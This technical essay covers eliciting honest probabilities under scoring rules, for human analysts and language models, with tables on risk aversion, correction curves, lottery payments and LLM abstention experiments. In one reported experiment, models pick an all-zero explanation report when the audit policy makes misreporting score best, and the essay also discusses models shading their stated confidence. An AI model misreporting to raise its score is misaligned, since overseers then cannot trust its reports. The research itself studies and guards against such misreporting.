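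The refusal to abstain could reflect either a risk-seeking utility or a failure to take the penalty into account. GPT-5-mini's average confidence under high penalties was 0.67. At that confidence, exponential utility with θ at about −0.4 or below favours answering however large the penalty is, because utility levels off as losses grow. But other experiments suggest that many models apply the stated rule poorly or not at all.

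*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the source of Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule, proposes stating the threshold in test instructions so that one model can serve both cautious and bold users. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested an equivalent rule on 12 checkpoints of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t, so the models should have answered only when their chance of being correct was above t.

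At a threshold of t = 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so the wording affected abstention far more than the payoff did. Without the line, some models abstained on a question at a low threshold but answered it at a higher one. For one checkpoint, the decisions on up to 40% of questions were inconsistent with any fixed belief under the rule.

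To test whether the models didn't know how likely they were to be right, Moon gave them the probability that a candidate answer was correct. The prompt also stated the threshold and let them either give the answer or abstain. The models scored 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, so better calibration would not have helped them. A risk attitude fitted to choices like these would mostly reflect a failure to apply the rule.

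Larger models respond to stated incentives. Moon reports that four frontier models in Kalai and colleagues' case study abstained more often as the threshold t rose, but all four still scored worse at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 than they would have by always abstaining.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found a similar response when the prompt told models step by step to choose an answer, rate their confidence, and abstain if it was below the threshold. The researchers also changed the strength of the internal signal for confidence in one model, Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained less when they strengthened the signal and more when they weakened it, so confidence does influence the decision to abstain.

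Yet according to Moon's summary of the same study, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. The questions had four options, so a blind guess would be right 25% of the time and the model should almost never have abstained. Judged by these decisions alone, models would seem to take too much risk in one experiment and too little in another. Differences in prompt wording probably explain more of this than any attitude to risk.

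### Following a payoff table or working one out

An experiment on self-explanations separates a model's ability to see which response scores best from its ability to act on it, which the penalty studies mix together. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models rate from 0 to 1 how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. A verifier would check some of these ratings by altering that part of the question a few times and counting how often the answer changed. The score for a checked rating was minus the squared difference between the rating and the fraction of trials in which the answer changed.

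The score is proper if the choice of ratings to check doesn't depend on the ratings. But in one version, the verifier checked higher ratings more often. Suppose altering a part changes the answer half the time, and the verifier tries three alterations. Even a truthful rating of 0.5 then loses 0.083 on average when checked, because three trials give a noisy estimate. A rating of 0 is never checked and loses nothing, so a model that maximizes its expected score will rate everything at 0. If the verifier picks what to check at random, truthful ratings again get the best expected score.

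The researchers showed five models a menu of possible reports, including the truthful one and one with every rating at 0. When the menu listed each option's expected reward, the models almost always picked the all-zero report under the first policy and the truthful report under the second. When the researchers described the checking policy but left out the rewards, the models chose the truthful report much less often under the second policy. The models were therefore much better at acting on stated rewards than at working them out from the policy.

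This result reveals little about risk attitudes. The researchers had already averaged the rewards over the possible outcomes and instructed the model to maximize its expected reward, so it only had to find the largest number in the table. A test of risk attitudes would have to show the reward for each report if the event happens and if it does not, with no instruction about averages.

The effect of describing a scoring rule also depends on how well the reader can work out the rule's consequences. People have this problem too, and some misreport more after learning the details of the incentives.

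### Past scores as feedback

*REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) showed models the scores they had already earned instead of promising them a score. The models first played 50 rounds of a game with four-option questions, stating their confidence each time and receiving points under a logarithmic rule. At 90% confidence, a correct answer earned 55 points and a wrong one lost 87. At 99%, a correct answer earned 60 and a wrong one lost 187. The researchers then placed a record of all 50 rounds before new questions. The record listed every score, kept a running tally of accuracy and average confidence, and labelled the model overconfident where that applied.

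The calibration error in the table is the average for four models on three tests.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.5% | 0.311 |
| Record of past scores | 62.6% | 0.279 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 |
| Both | 77.4% | 0.130 |

Reasoning step by step produced most of the improvement, partly because it raised the models' accuracy closer to their high confidence. The record helped less, but it helped both with and without the reasoning.

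A comparison of scoring rules gives a good clue to whether the record worked as an incentive or as information. Fang and colleagues replaced the logarithmic rule with one that gives a score of c − 1/4 for a correct answer at confidence c and −(c − 1/4) for a wrong one. This rule is not strictly proper, although they describe it that way. If the chance of being correct is q, the expected score is (2q − 1)(c − 1/4), so the best report is the highest confidence allowed when q is above one half and the lowest when q is below it.

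A model that had learned to pursue points under this rule should have moved its reported confidence to the extremes. Instead, in tests on two models, the average calibration error was only 0.011 higher than with the logarithmic rule. The models seem to have used the record as evidence that they had been overconfident, and that evidence was much the same under either rule. Past scores are therefore useful for calibration even if a model isn't pursuing points, but *REHEARSE* can't show how a model responds to a reward.

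### What a payment to a model could be

A payment can influence a reporter only if the reporter values it, expects to receive it and understands how it depends on the report. Economists who pay students in cash can largely assume the first two conditions, but Yamin and colleagues warn that both are doubtful for a language model.

Most of the rewards in these experiments are points that exist only in the prompt. The model cannot spend them, and in a single exchange it has usually finished responding before anyone calculates them. Promising dollars would not obviously be better, since a model normally has no account to receive them and no way to check whether anyone paid. Researchers could attach real consequences to the score, such as a donation or a larger computing budget for the rest of the task. These would give the model a reason to care about its score only if it already wanted them,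 and it would still have to trust the researchers' promise.

A score used in training affects a model whether or not the model predicts it, but it isn't an incentive that the model takes into account. Such training can also complicate experiments with prompts, because a model trained on prompts that announce a scoring rule may have learned which answers tend to follow such announcements. Its response would then reflect past rewards, even if the promise of a new reward had no effect.

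A promised incentive can still change a model's answer even if the promise isn't credible. Models follow instructions and play roles, and a model can treat a scoring rule as the rules of a game it has been asked to play well. Its apparent risk attitude then depends partly on what it takes "playing well" to mean. Telling it to maximize the expected score is telling it to be risk neutral, while telling it to avoid penalties, as Wang, Zhou and colleagues did in one version of their prompt, encourages caution. Researchers who want to measure the model's own attitude should leave out both instructions.

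### How one could detect a risk distortion

None of these experiments shows a language model shading its stated confidence because of risk. The squared-error notice changed one model's reports, but the direction is unknown. The best hint of risk aversion is that weaker models are reluctant to bet, but this concerns choices rather than stated confidence, and it nearly disappears in the strongest model. The penalty studies mostly show that models have difficulty applying a rule. Together, these results are only weak evidence that models never shade their reports, because no study both rewarded the stated confidence and measured whether it rose or fell.

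A better experiment would use an event whose probability the model knows. Suppose an urn contains 75 red balls and 25 blue ones, and the model must report the probability of drawing red. The researchers would first ask with no payment, then offer the investor's quadratic payment with maximums of 1, 100 and 1,000 points. A risk-neutral model should report 0.75 every time, while a risk-averse model with θ = 0.01 per point should report about 0.75, 0.68 and 0.55 for the three payments.

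A model that ignored the points would also report 0.75, as would one that had learned from textbooks that the quadratic rule rewards honesty. The researchers could distinguish these models from one that pursues points by adding the linear payment, which gives 100r points for a red ball and 100(1 − r) for a blue one. Both the risk-neutral model and the risk-averse one should then report 1. If the model still reports 0.75, the payment isn't determining its answer, and there is no risk distortion to correct.

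## Measuring the risk attitude separately and correcting for it

A report of 0.68 to the investor could come from a risk-neutral analyst who believes 0.68 or from one with θ = 0.01 who believes 0.75. Separate evidence about the analyst's attitude to risk can distinguish the two. The investor can then either change the payment in advance so that the analyst does best by reporting honestly, or keep the payment and calculate the analyst's belief from the report.

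### Building the correction into the payment

Let h₁ be a proper score if the event happens and h₀ the score if it does not. Instead of paying the score itself, the investor pays U⁻¹(h), the sum of money whose utility equals the score. The analyst's expected utility is then

p·U(U⁻¹(h₁)) + (1 − p)·U(U⁻¹(h₀)) = p·h₁ + (1 − p)·h₀,

which is highest at r = p because h is proper. *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* credits the idea to Winkler in 1969 and works out the case of logarithmic utility. Applying U⁻¹ to the logarithmic rule gives a payment of r if the event happens and 1 − r if it does not. This is the linear payment that makes a risk-neutral reporter state 0 or 1, yet for someone with logarithmic utility it is strictly proper.

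The score must lie within the range of values that U can take. Exponential utility is always negative, so we first stretch the quadratic score to run from U(0) to U(100). If q = 1 − (r − x)², the payment is

−(1/θ)·log[1 − (1 − e^(−100θ))·q].

The table compares this with the investor's original payment for θ = 0.01. The last column is the certainty equivalent of the adjusted payment for an analyst with a belief of 0.75.

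| Report | Original payment, success / failure | Adjusted payment, success / failure | Value to the analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 / 75 | 64.3 / 64.3 | 64.3 |
| 0.6 | 84 / 64 | 75.7 / 51.8 | 69.2 |
| 0.75 | 93.8 / 43.8 | 89.8 / 32.4 | 72.1 |
| 0.9 | 99 / 19 | 98.3 / 12.8 | 69.2 |
| 1 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 64.3 |

The honest report is now the best one for the analyst. It is riskier than before, because its two possible payments differ by 57 instead of 50. But the adjustment also lowers the safe payment for reporting 0.5 by nearly 11, which matters more to the analyst than the extra risk.

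Liu and Saona describe every rule that is proper for a reporter with exponential utility and a known θ. The payment must have the form

s(r, x) = −(1/θ)·log[G(r) + g(r)·(x − r)],

where G is a positive concave curve over the beliefs from 0 to 1 and g(r) is its slope at r. This resembles the construction for risk-neutral reporters, in which each report picks a tangent line to a convex curve. Here the line gives the expected value of e^(−θs), which the reporter wants to make as small as possible. A concave curve lies below its tangent lines, so the reporter does best with the line that touches the curve at the true belief. For the adjusted payment in the table, G(r) = 0.368 + 0.632·r(1 − r).

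Even an honest analyst needs a reason to do the research. Liu and Saona show that, when payments must stay within fixed limits, no rule gives a stronger incentive to acquire information than one that treats all reports above the prior probability alike, and all reports below it alike. Such a rule rewards the analyst for learning which way the evidence points, but gives no reason to report exactly how far. An investor who wants a precise probability may have to accept a weaker incentive to do the research.

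### When the estimate of θ is wrong

Suppose the investor designs the payment for an estimate θ̂ while the analyst's true value is θ. The first-order condition becomes

logit r = logit p − (θ − θ̂)·(s₁ − s₀),

where s₁ and s₀ are the adjusted payments for success and failure. The analyst therefore behaves as if only the error in the estimate were left as risk aversion. If the estimate is too high, that remainder is negative and the report is too extreme. For a belief of 0.75, the formula gives these reports:

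| True θ | Report under the original payment | Report under the payment designed for θ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.005 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

Correcting with an estimate of θ = 0.01 does more harm than no correction if the true value is 0.005, but still helps a little if the true value is 0.02.

The errors could be much larger for language models. If one point is again treated as one percentage point of return, Buchanan and Foster's estimates for Llama 3.1 8B correspond to a θ of about 0.018 with their standard wording and almost 0 with their compact wording. If the payments were designed for the first value but the model had the second, it would report 0.94 for a belief of 0.75. No set of fixed payments can elicit an exact probability at every θ, which is one reason to offer chances of a prize instead.

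### Reading reports back through a correction curve

The second approach leaves the payment alone. Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues, in *A Truth-Serum for Non-Bayesians*, also avoid having to estimate a utility function. They ask each person for reports on events with known probabilities, under the same scoring rule as the questions of interest. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker (2011), in *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs*, set out the procedure in three steps:

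1. Note the report r on the event of interest.
2. Find an event of known probability p on which the same person also reports r.
3. Take p as the person's belief about the event of interest.

Curved utility and probability weighting affect both reports in the same way, so they cancel out and nobody has to measure either one.

In Offerman and colleagues' experiment, subjects first judged 100 statements about real shares on the Amsterdam exchange. For each one, they saw an unnamed share's price from January to June of an unnamed year and gave the probability that its price on 31 December fell within a marked range. They then judged 20 statements about a roll of two ten-sided dice, such as that the result would be between 1 and 25. The scores came from a quadratic rule with a maximum of 10,000 points. A report of 30% earned 5,100 points if the statement was true and 9,100 if it was false. After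 typing a probability, subjects saw both possible scores and could change their answer.

The instructions showed that honest reports maximize the total score over many repetitions of the same kind of statement. They then said that the real statements would not repeat, and told subjects to choose whatever they liked best. This explained how the rule worked without telling subjects to be risk neutral.

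The experiment also varied the payment. In one treatment, the researchers picked one of the 120 statements at random and paid a euro for every 500 points, so a single report could be worth 20 euros. In two others, they added up all the scores and paid a euro for every 60,000 points. The maximum was again 20 euros, but each report was worth at most 17 cents. One of these two treatments also avoided the word "probability" and asked only for a number. A subject with exponential utility should shade their reports far less when the scores are added up, so a correction curve drawn under one payment scheme need not be valid under another.

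Offerman and Palley report that the 93 subjects who judged the dice answered exactly 50% in 15.3% of cases, an average of about three answers in 20, although only 5% of the statements had that probability. Kothiyal and colleagues nevertheless write that the failure to distinguish beliefs near one half was not prominent in these data. Both descriptions can be correct if the extra answers came mostly from statements with probabilities near one half, such as 45% and 55%. The correction works for every report except 50%, which still corresponds to a range of beliefs.

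The earlier study by Sonnemans and Offerman shows how much a correction can change a report. They drew each subject's curve from choices between gambles. One subject's choices corresponded to a report of 62.5% at a known probability of 60% and a report of 77.5% at 70%. Interpolating between these points turns a report of 70% into a belief of 65%. The curve stayed at a report of 100% for known probabilities between 90% and 100%, so they turned a report of 100% into 95%, the middle of that range.

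Most corrections were small, with the corrected belief within five percentage points of the report in 79% of decisions and equal to it in a third. But a single estimate in that study paid at most 1.25 guilders, or about 56 US cents, so subjects had little reason to shade their reports away from their beliefs.

### Getting rid of the flat stretch

Adding a constant to one payment can remove the flat part of the curve, as in Carvalho and colleagues' example with the large bonus. Kothiyal and colleagues recommend doing this before drawing the curve. If the rule pays 2 − (1 − r)² when the event happens and 1 − r² when it doesn't, the payment is always at least as high when the event happens, so the event's weight no longer changes with the report.

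Suppose a person has square-root utility and the probability weighting curve that Kothiyal and colleagues use as an illustration. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, this person reports 0.5 for every probability from 0.43 to 0.57. Under the changed rule, the formulas give a report of about 0.38 for a known probability of 0.5, and about 0.41 for 0.55. These reports are far from the probabilities, but each one corresponds to a single probability, so the three steps work for every probability. However, the method requires bounded payments, which rules out the logarithmic score.

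The changed rule also lets researchers measure the curve both above and below one half. Under an ordinary scoring rule, an event that someone considers unlikely never earns that person the higher payment, so researchers can't observe the weight it would receive if it did. They have to assume that the curve below one half mirrors the curve above it.

Drawing a curve for every person takes a lot of work, and Offerman and Palley offer a shortcut. They shift the quadratic score so that a report of one half earns 0, and then divide every negative score by a number L. If L equals the person's loss aversion λ, and utility is otherwise linear with no probability weighting, the value of a report above one half is

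(expected score before the division) / [p + λ(1 − p)].

The denominator doesn't depend on the report, so the honest report is best. For a person with λ = 2.4 and a belief of 0.7, reporting 0.7 is now worth 0.11, reporting 0.6 is worth 0.08 and reporting 0.5 is worth 0. Under the original rule, this person would have reported 0.5.

In their experiment, a single L based on earlier estimates for the general population brought reports very close to the true probabilities. Fitting a separate L to each subject did no better. This makes the method easier to use on people, but we can't infer from a human average which L would suit a language model.

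A person's report still reflects their decision weights when the payment is U⁻¹(h). *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights* uses this to measure the person's weighting function, by asking them to report on events with known probabilities. Inverting this function then recovers their beliefs about other events from their reports.

With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains, beliefs of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 about three outcomes become reports of about 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29. The last two reports are practically the same, although the person considers the second outcome four times as likely as the third. The beliefs can still be recovered from the reports. The first report, 0.42, is the weight of a probability of 0.5, so the first belief is 0.5. The first two reports add up to 0.71, which is the weight of 0.9, so the second belief must be 0.4. That leaves 0.1 for the third.

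### Estimating beliefs and risk attitudes together

A correction curve requires the same person to complete both tasks under identical incentives. In *Estimating Subjective Probabilities*, Andersen, Fountain and colleagues (2010) dropped that requirement by fitting one statistical model to two kinds of decision. Their 140 subjects chose between lotteries with known probabilities and prizes from $0 to $100, and also reported probabilities under a scoring rule with the same range of payments. The researchers assumed a form for the utility function, then estimated the risk attitudes and beliefs that together made all the choices and reports most likely. The lottery choices could come from different people than the reports, as long as both groups belong to the same population.

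This approach also shows how uncertain a corrected belief is. Andersen and colleagues give the example of a subject who reports 67%. That report gives the belief precisely only if the subject is known to be exactly risk neutral. With exponential utility and a θ between 0.005 and 0.02 per dollar, the belief could be anywhere from 71% to 80%. Correcting the report with a single best estimate of θ would hide this range.

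About half the subjects faced the linear payment instead of the quadratic one. A risk-neutral person paid this way reports 0 or 1, but a sufficiently risk-averse person reports something in between. With θ = 0.05 per dollar, someone whose belief is 0.75 reports 0.61, and a researcher who knows θ can calculate the belief from the report. So an improper rule can still reveal a belief if the researcher has measured the reporter's risk attitude and the reporter is risk averse enough.

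Andersen and colleagues found that correcting for risk changed the inferred beliefs significantly, both under expected utility and with probability weighting. Sonnemans and Offerman had found almost no effect. The difference in stakes is a plausible explanation, since a single report could earn up to $100 in Andersen and colleagues' study and about half a dollar in Sonnemans and Offerman's, but the methods also differ. Joint estimation relies on having the right model of choice, and an error in that model produces an error in the inferred beliefs. A correction curve avoids this problem but assumes that people distort known and unknown probabilities in the same way. Kothiyal and colleagues warn that even a corrected number may combine a degree of belief with a dislike of not knowing the odds.

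### What recalibration cannot tell apart

Developers usually correct a language model's confidence by recalibration, which means comparing its stated probabilities with results and adjusting them to match. In Sarfati and colleagues' data, 70% of the forecasts stated at 0.93 came true, so a developer would replace later forecasts of 0.93 with 0.70. This requires no theory of why the original number was wrong.

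For the same reason, it can't separate a wrong belief from a distorted report. Suppose a model with belief b reports D(b), and the events it assigns belief b happen with frequency F(b). Researchers observe only the reports and the frequencies. For any increasing distortion D, some F would produce the same data. If events forecast at 0.93 happen 70% of the time, the model could be honestly reporting an overconfident belief, exaggerating an accurate belief of 0.7, or doing some of both.

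A correction curve helps separate errors in people's beliefs from errors in how they report them. In Sonnemans and Offerman's experiment, subjects estimated the probability that a series of tosses came from a biased coin. Their average report was 60.8%, while correct use of the evidence would have given 45.9%. The subjects could have misjudged the coins or misreported their judgments. The corrected beliefs averaged 60.3%, so almost all of the error was in the beliefs.

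Even for someone who only wants numbers that match the facts, it matters whether a model's reports are off because of its risk attitude or a mistaken belief, since the two behave differently when conditions change. Suppose a model has accurate beliefs but shades its reports under the quadratic rule with θ = 1. It reports 0.825 when the true chance is 0.9, and recalibration fitted to such reports maps 0.825 back to 0.9. If someone then multiplies the points in the prompt by ten, the model reports 0.59, which the old recalibration maps to only 0.63. If the cause had been a mistaken belief, the recalibration would still have worked after the change in points.

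### A correction curve for a language model

The obvious way to separate the two is to repeat Offerman and colleagues' experiment with a model. Researchers would put dice statements and real questions in the same prompt, with the same scoring rule and points, and use the dice statements to plot the model's reports against the known probabilities. Suppose the model reports 0.83 when the dice give a probability of 0.9, and also reports 0.83 for a set of diagnoses of which 70% are correct. Recalibration alone would show 13 percentage points of overconfidence. But the dice curve converts a report of 0.83 to a belief of 0.9, so the model is overconfident by 20 points, and its cautious reporting hides 7 of them.

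The main difficulty is that a model may copy the probability from the prompt. Researchers would then learn nothing from a perfectly straight curve about how the model reports its confidence in a diagnosis. The assumption that distortions carry over from known to unknown probabilities is debatable for people, and it looks weaker for models, which often treat small gambles as maths problems. Researchers could disguise the known probabilities, for instance by having the model work them out from a long description, but better disguises would leave them less certain of what the model believes.

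One way to check whether the curve carries over from dice to diagnoses is to change the size of the reward. If a tenfold increase in points shifts both sets of reports by amounts that fit a single θ, the curve probably carries over. If only one set shifts, it does not.

The correction also has practical problems. The models that Yamin and colleagues tested gave answers that varied between attempts with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it would take about 100 repetitions to measure a point on the curve to within about 0.01. Models that use only a handful of confidence values would also produce a curve with flat steps, and a report on a flat step corresponds to a range of beliefs. Judging by the estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, the curve might also apply only to the wording the researchers used to measure it.

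### Applying the costs outside the model

These corrections are unnecessary if the prompt gives the model no reason to misreport its confidence. A user can ask the model for its confidence without attaching a score to the answer, then have a separate program weigh that number against how bad a mistake would be.

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, work out the rule that such a program should follow. A correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one loses L, and refusing a question that has an answer loses C. If the answer has a probability p of being correct, giving it is worth p − (1 − p)·L on average, so the program should pass it on when

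p ≥ (L − C)/(1 + L).

With C = 2, the threshold is 0.73 when the penalty L for a mistake is 10, and 0.97 when it is 100. Lei and colleagues derived L for each of their 15,000 questions from the judgments of language models, which compared four questions at a time and picked the ones where a failure would have the most and the least serious consequences. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the order produced by 25 human annotators.

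Half of the questions had answers, and the other half should have been refused because they lacked information or rested on a false premise. To evaluate a model, the researchers ranked its responses by some measure of confidence, kept those above a cut-off and replaced the rest with refusals. They averaged the value of the outcome over every possible cut-off and rescaled the average so that 0 was the worst possible result and 1 the best.

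For all five models in this comparison, ranking responses by stated confidence gave a better result than using only the model's decision to answer or refuse. The gain was about 0.06 without a hint that refusing was allowed, and 0.03 to 0.04 with the hint. So the models' stated confidence contained useful information that was missing from their decisions. Wang, Zhou and colleagues had found the same when they applied an external threshold to stated confidence.

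Instructing the models to consider the risk of each question themselves before answering was less reliable. It improved the result by 0.14 for one model and by less than 0.01 for another, and it did worse than the simple hint about refusing for three of the four models tested.

Lei and colleagues' measure depends only on the order of the responses, so shading a model's confidence doesn't change it. But shading can change which answers meet a fixed threshold. If the penalty for a mistake is 20, the program should release only answers with at least an 86% chance of being correct. If a model's confidence is 0.9 but it reports 0.825, the program will withhold the answer even though 0.9 is above the threshold. Leaving the score out of the prompt removes the reason for this kind of shading, but it also removes any reward for honesty, and the model's confidence may still be badly calibrated. The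 program should therefore use results from questions asked with the same prompt to recalibrate the reported confidence before comparing it with the threshold.

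## Paying in chances of a prize instead of amounts

An investor who does not know the analyst's θ can still make honest reporting the analyst's best choice by offering a fixed prize and using the score to set the chance of winning it. Under this lottery payment, the analyst either wins the prize or does not, so no report offers a guaranteed sum.

### What fixed payments cannot do

Schlag and van der Weele (2013), in *Eliciting Probabilities, Means, Medians, Variances and Covariances without Assuming Risk Neutrality*, prove that no schedule of fixed payments induces every reporter to be honest. That is why a lottery is useful. The investor observes only whether the event happened, and knows neither the analyst's belief nor the analyst's utility function.

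The problem shows up in the first-order condition. Let S₁(r) be the payment if the event happens and S₀(r) the payment if it does not. An honest report is best at belief p only if

p·U′(S₁)·S₁′(p) + (1 − p)·U′(S₀)·S₀′(p) = 0.

The two values of U′ are equal and cancel for a risk-neutral reporter, but if U is strictly concave, they differ wherever S₁ and S₀ differ, and the balance fails. Schlag and van der Weele show that S₁ − S₀ has to rise with the report, so the two payments are equal for at most one report.

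Knowing that the analyst has exponential utility, but not the value of θ, doesn't solve the investor's problem. Liu and Saona prove this by letting θ grow without limit, so that only the worse of the two payments matters. If one report had a higher worst payment than the others, an extremely risk-averse analyst would choose it whatever they believed. All reports strictly between 0 and 1 must therefore have the same worst payment. Two reports that give this payment in the same state must also pay the same in the other state, or every analyst would pick the one that pays more.

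This leaves at most two payment pairs, one better if the project succeeds and the other better if it fails. An extremely risk-averse analyst switches between them at a belief of 1/2. Less risk-averse analysts do the same only if the two higher payments are equal. The investor then learns only which outcome the analyst thinks is more likely. If there is only one pair, the investor learns nothing. According to Liu and Saona, Lambert showed in 2011 that fixed payments have much the same limitation for a far broader class of preferences, and that randomizing over fixed prizes overcomes it.

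The surviving rule works at every θ because it has only two possible payments, and the analyst's report affects only the chance of getting the better one. A lottery keeps the same two payments, but that chance varies smoothly with the report.

### One round of the binarized scoring rule

The statistician Cedric Smith described payment in lottery tickets in 1961. Smith presented the idea as adapted from Leonard Savage, who ten years later attributed it to Smith. Roth and Malouf first used it to induce risk neutrality in an experiment in 1979, and Allen applied it to probabilities in 1987. Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, developed the version that is now standard:

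1. The reporter states a probability r.
2. The experimenter observes the outcome x and calculates the squared error (r − x)².
3. The experimenter draws a random number K, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely.
4. The reporter wins the prize if the squared error is below K, and otherwise gets a smaller prize or pays a penalty.

In an earlier version of the paper, *The Binarized Scoring Rule of Belief Elicitation* (2010), a participant starts with 1,000 yen, gains 600 for winning and loses 200 for not winning. Suppose that 75 of the 100 balls in an urn are red, and the participant reports a 0.75 chance of drawing red. If the ball is red, the squared error is 0.0625. A random number of 0.40 is larger than this, so the participant wins and leaves with 1,600 yen. If the ball is another colour, the squared error is 0.5625, and with the same random number the participant leaves with 800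 yen.

The chance that K exceeds the squared error is 1 minus that error. Reporting 0.75 therefore wins the prize 93.75% of the time if the ball is red and 43.75% of the time if it is not, or 81.25% overall. Reporting 0.5 wins it 75% of the time either way. These are the investor's original payments, with percentages in place of money.

### Why the utility function drops out

Let A be the better payment, B the worse one and w the overall chance of getting A. The reporter's expected utility is

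w·U(A) + (1 − w)·U(B) = U(B) + [U(A) − U(B)]·w.

The term in square brackets is a positive constant for any increasing U. Expected utility is therefore a straight line in w, whether U is concave, convex or kinked between the two payments. All reporters want the highest w, which under the quadratic rule is 1 plus the expected score calculated earlier:

w = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The honest report maximizes this, and a misreport lowers the chance of winning by (r − p)².

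Paying in chances of a prize is closely related to using the adjusted payments U⁻¹(h). Suppose the investor pays either 100 or nothing. For an analyst with θ = 0.01, a 75% chance of 100 has a certainty equivalent of 64.3, which equals the adjusted payment for a report of 0.5. The analyst's own utility function determines what the chance is worth to them, so the investor doesn't need to know that function.

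The lottery exposes the analyst to more risk than the original payment did. When the analyst's belief is 0.75, the lottery pays 81.25 on average, but this analyst values it at 72.1, compared with 78.7 for an honest report under the original payment. A cautious analyst might therefore want a larger prize before agreeing to take part.

Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, point out that the method works for any proper score with an upper and a lower limit. The investor rescales the score to run from 0 to 1 and uses it as the chance of winning. The logarithmic rule has no lower limit, but the method still works if the investor accepts only reports from 0.01 to 0.99. The chance of winning is then 1 + log(q)/4.605, where q is the probability the analyst gave to what happened.

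Sandroni and Shmaya also apply the idea to Prelec's "truth serum", which scores people's opinions by comparing them with one another when no outcome will ever settle the question. The truth serum has an equilibrium in which everyone answers honestly. If its scores are bounded, converting them into chances of winning a prize preserves that equilibrium whatever people's attitudes to risk.

The method can also be used for reports other than probabilities. Hossain and Okui replace the squared error with other measures of error. With the absolute error, for example, the best report is the median of one's beliefs about a quantity. The error must never exceed the largest possible K, because any larger error would leave no chance of winning, regardless of its size.

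### What the reporter has to accept

The proof used expected utility, but the result holds under weaker assumptions. The reporter must prefer a higher chance of the better payment, a condition economists call dominance. The reporter must also have a definite probability for the event and combine it correctly with the chance from the random draw.

Someone who distorts probabilities can satisfy both conditions. If they treat a chance w as W(w), and W always rises with w, then the report that maximizes w also maximizes W(w). Hossain and Okui prove this for the original 1979 version of prospect theory, assuming that winning feels like a gain and losing does not. They therefore recommend paying losing participants nothing or imposing a penalty on them.

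It is riskier to assume that people combine the chances correctly. Suppose someone has linear utility and Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights, but thinks in two stages. They first decide how much a 93.75% ticket and a 43.75% ticket are each worth to them, then treat those values as the payments in a gamble on the event. With these weights, a person whose belief is 0.75 does best by reporting a little over 0.9, because the last few percentage points before certainty are worth so much to them. The same person would report 0.75 if they first combined the chances into one number, but experiments are needed to find out how often people do this.

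Offering several prizes can also bring risk aversion back. Suppose an investor asks an analyst the same question twice, with a separate draw and a separate prize each time, and the analyst has no use for a second prize. The analyst then wants to avoid losing both draws. If both reports are equal, the chance of losing both is p·(1 − r)⁴ + (1 − p)·r⁴, and this is lowest when

[r/(1 − r)]³ = p/(1 − p).

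With a belief of 0.75, the best report is only 0.59. Separate prizes cause no problem if the questions are independent, because a better chance of winning on one question is then an improvement whatever happens on the others. For related questions, the investor can offer one prize for the whole set, with a chance of winning equal to the average score.

### Matching probabilities

Karni proposed the main alternative in 2009, and Grether had suggested the same mechanism in 1981. The analyst states a probability r that the project will succeed, and the investor draws a random number t between 0 and 1. If t is above r, the analyst wins a prize with probability t. Otherwise, the analyst wins the same prize if the project succeeds.

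Suppose the analyst believes 0.75 but reports 0.6, and t comes out at 0.7. The analyst gets a 70% ticket and misses a bet that they think has a 75% chance. Overstating has a similar cost. With a report of 0.9 and a t of 0.8, the analyst is stuck with the 75% bet and misses an 80% ticket. A misreport costs the analyst something whenever t falls between the report and the belief. For any t outside that gap it makes no difference, so the analyst has nothing to gain from misreporting. The overall chance of winning is

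r·p + (1 − r²)/2 = (1 + p²)/2 − (r − p)²/2.

A misreport therefore lowers the chance of winning the prize by half as much as it would under the binarized rule. The random number doesn't have to be drawn uniformly, and drawing more values near 0.9 would strengthen the incentive to report precisely in that range. The same reasoning underlies Tan and colleagues' result that a score averaged over users' thresholds remains proper when the thresholds are weighted differently.

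The method can be explained as a list of simple choices, as Healy (2020) does in *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects*. In each row, the analyst chooses between winning the prize if the project succeeds and winning it with a stated chance, such as 1%, 2% or 3%. The investor then picks a row at random and carries out the analyst's choice. The row where the analyst switches from the project to the stated chance shows their belief. Healy's lecture slides (2026) define having a belief p as being indifferent between getting a sum if the event occurs and getting the same sum with probability p.

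Hao and Houser (2011) distinguish a "declarative" version, in which people state the number directly, from a "clock" version, which resembles an auction with a moving price. In theory, both work without assuming that people are risk neutral or maximize expected utility.

The method can also measure how sure people are of an answer they have already given. *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024) describes an experiment in which people first gave a probability under the binarized rule. They then chose between winning $3 if that probability was within three percentage points of the true value and winning $3 with a known chance. The known chance at which a person finds the two options equally good is their confidence in the first answer. Researchers could test a language model's confidence in its own answers in the same way.

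A dislike of unknown odds can distort the results. Suppose an analyst thinks a project has between a 60% and a 90% chance of success and judges every bet by its worst case. The analyst then treats a bet on success like a ticket with a 60% chance of winning the prize, and a bet on failure like a ticket with a 10% chance. An investor can't detect the distortion from either number alone, but can by asking about both success and failure, because the two numbers add up to 70% instead of 100%.

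### Lottery rewards in training

Developers could use the same idea in training by replacing a score s between 0 and 1 with a reward that is 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise. The average reward is still s, so plain policy-gradient training updates the model in the same direction on average.

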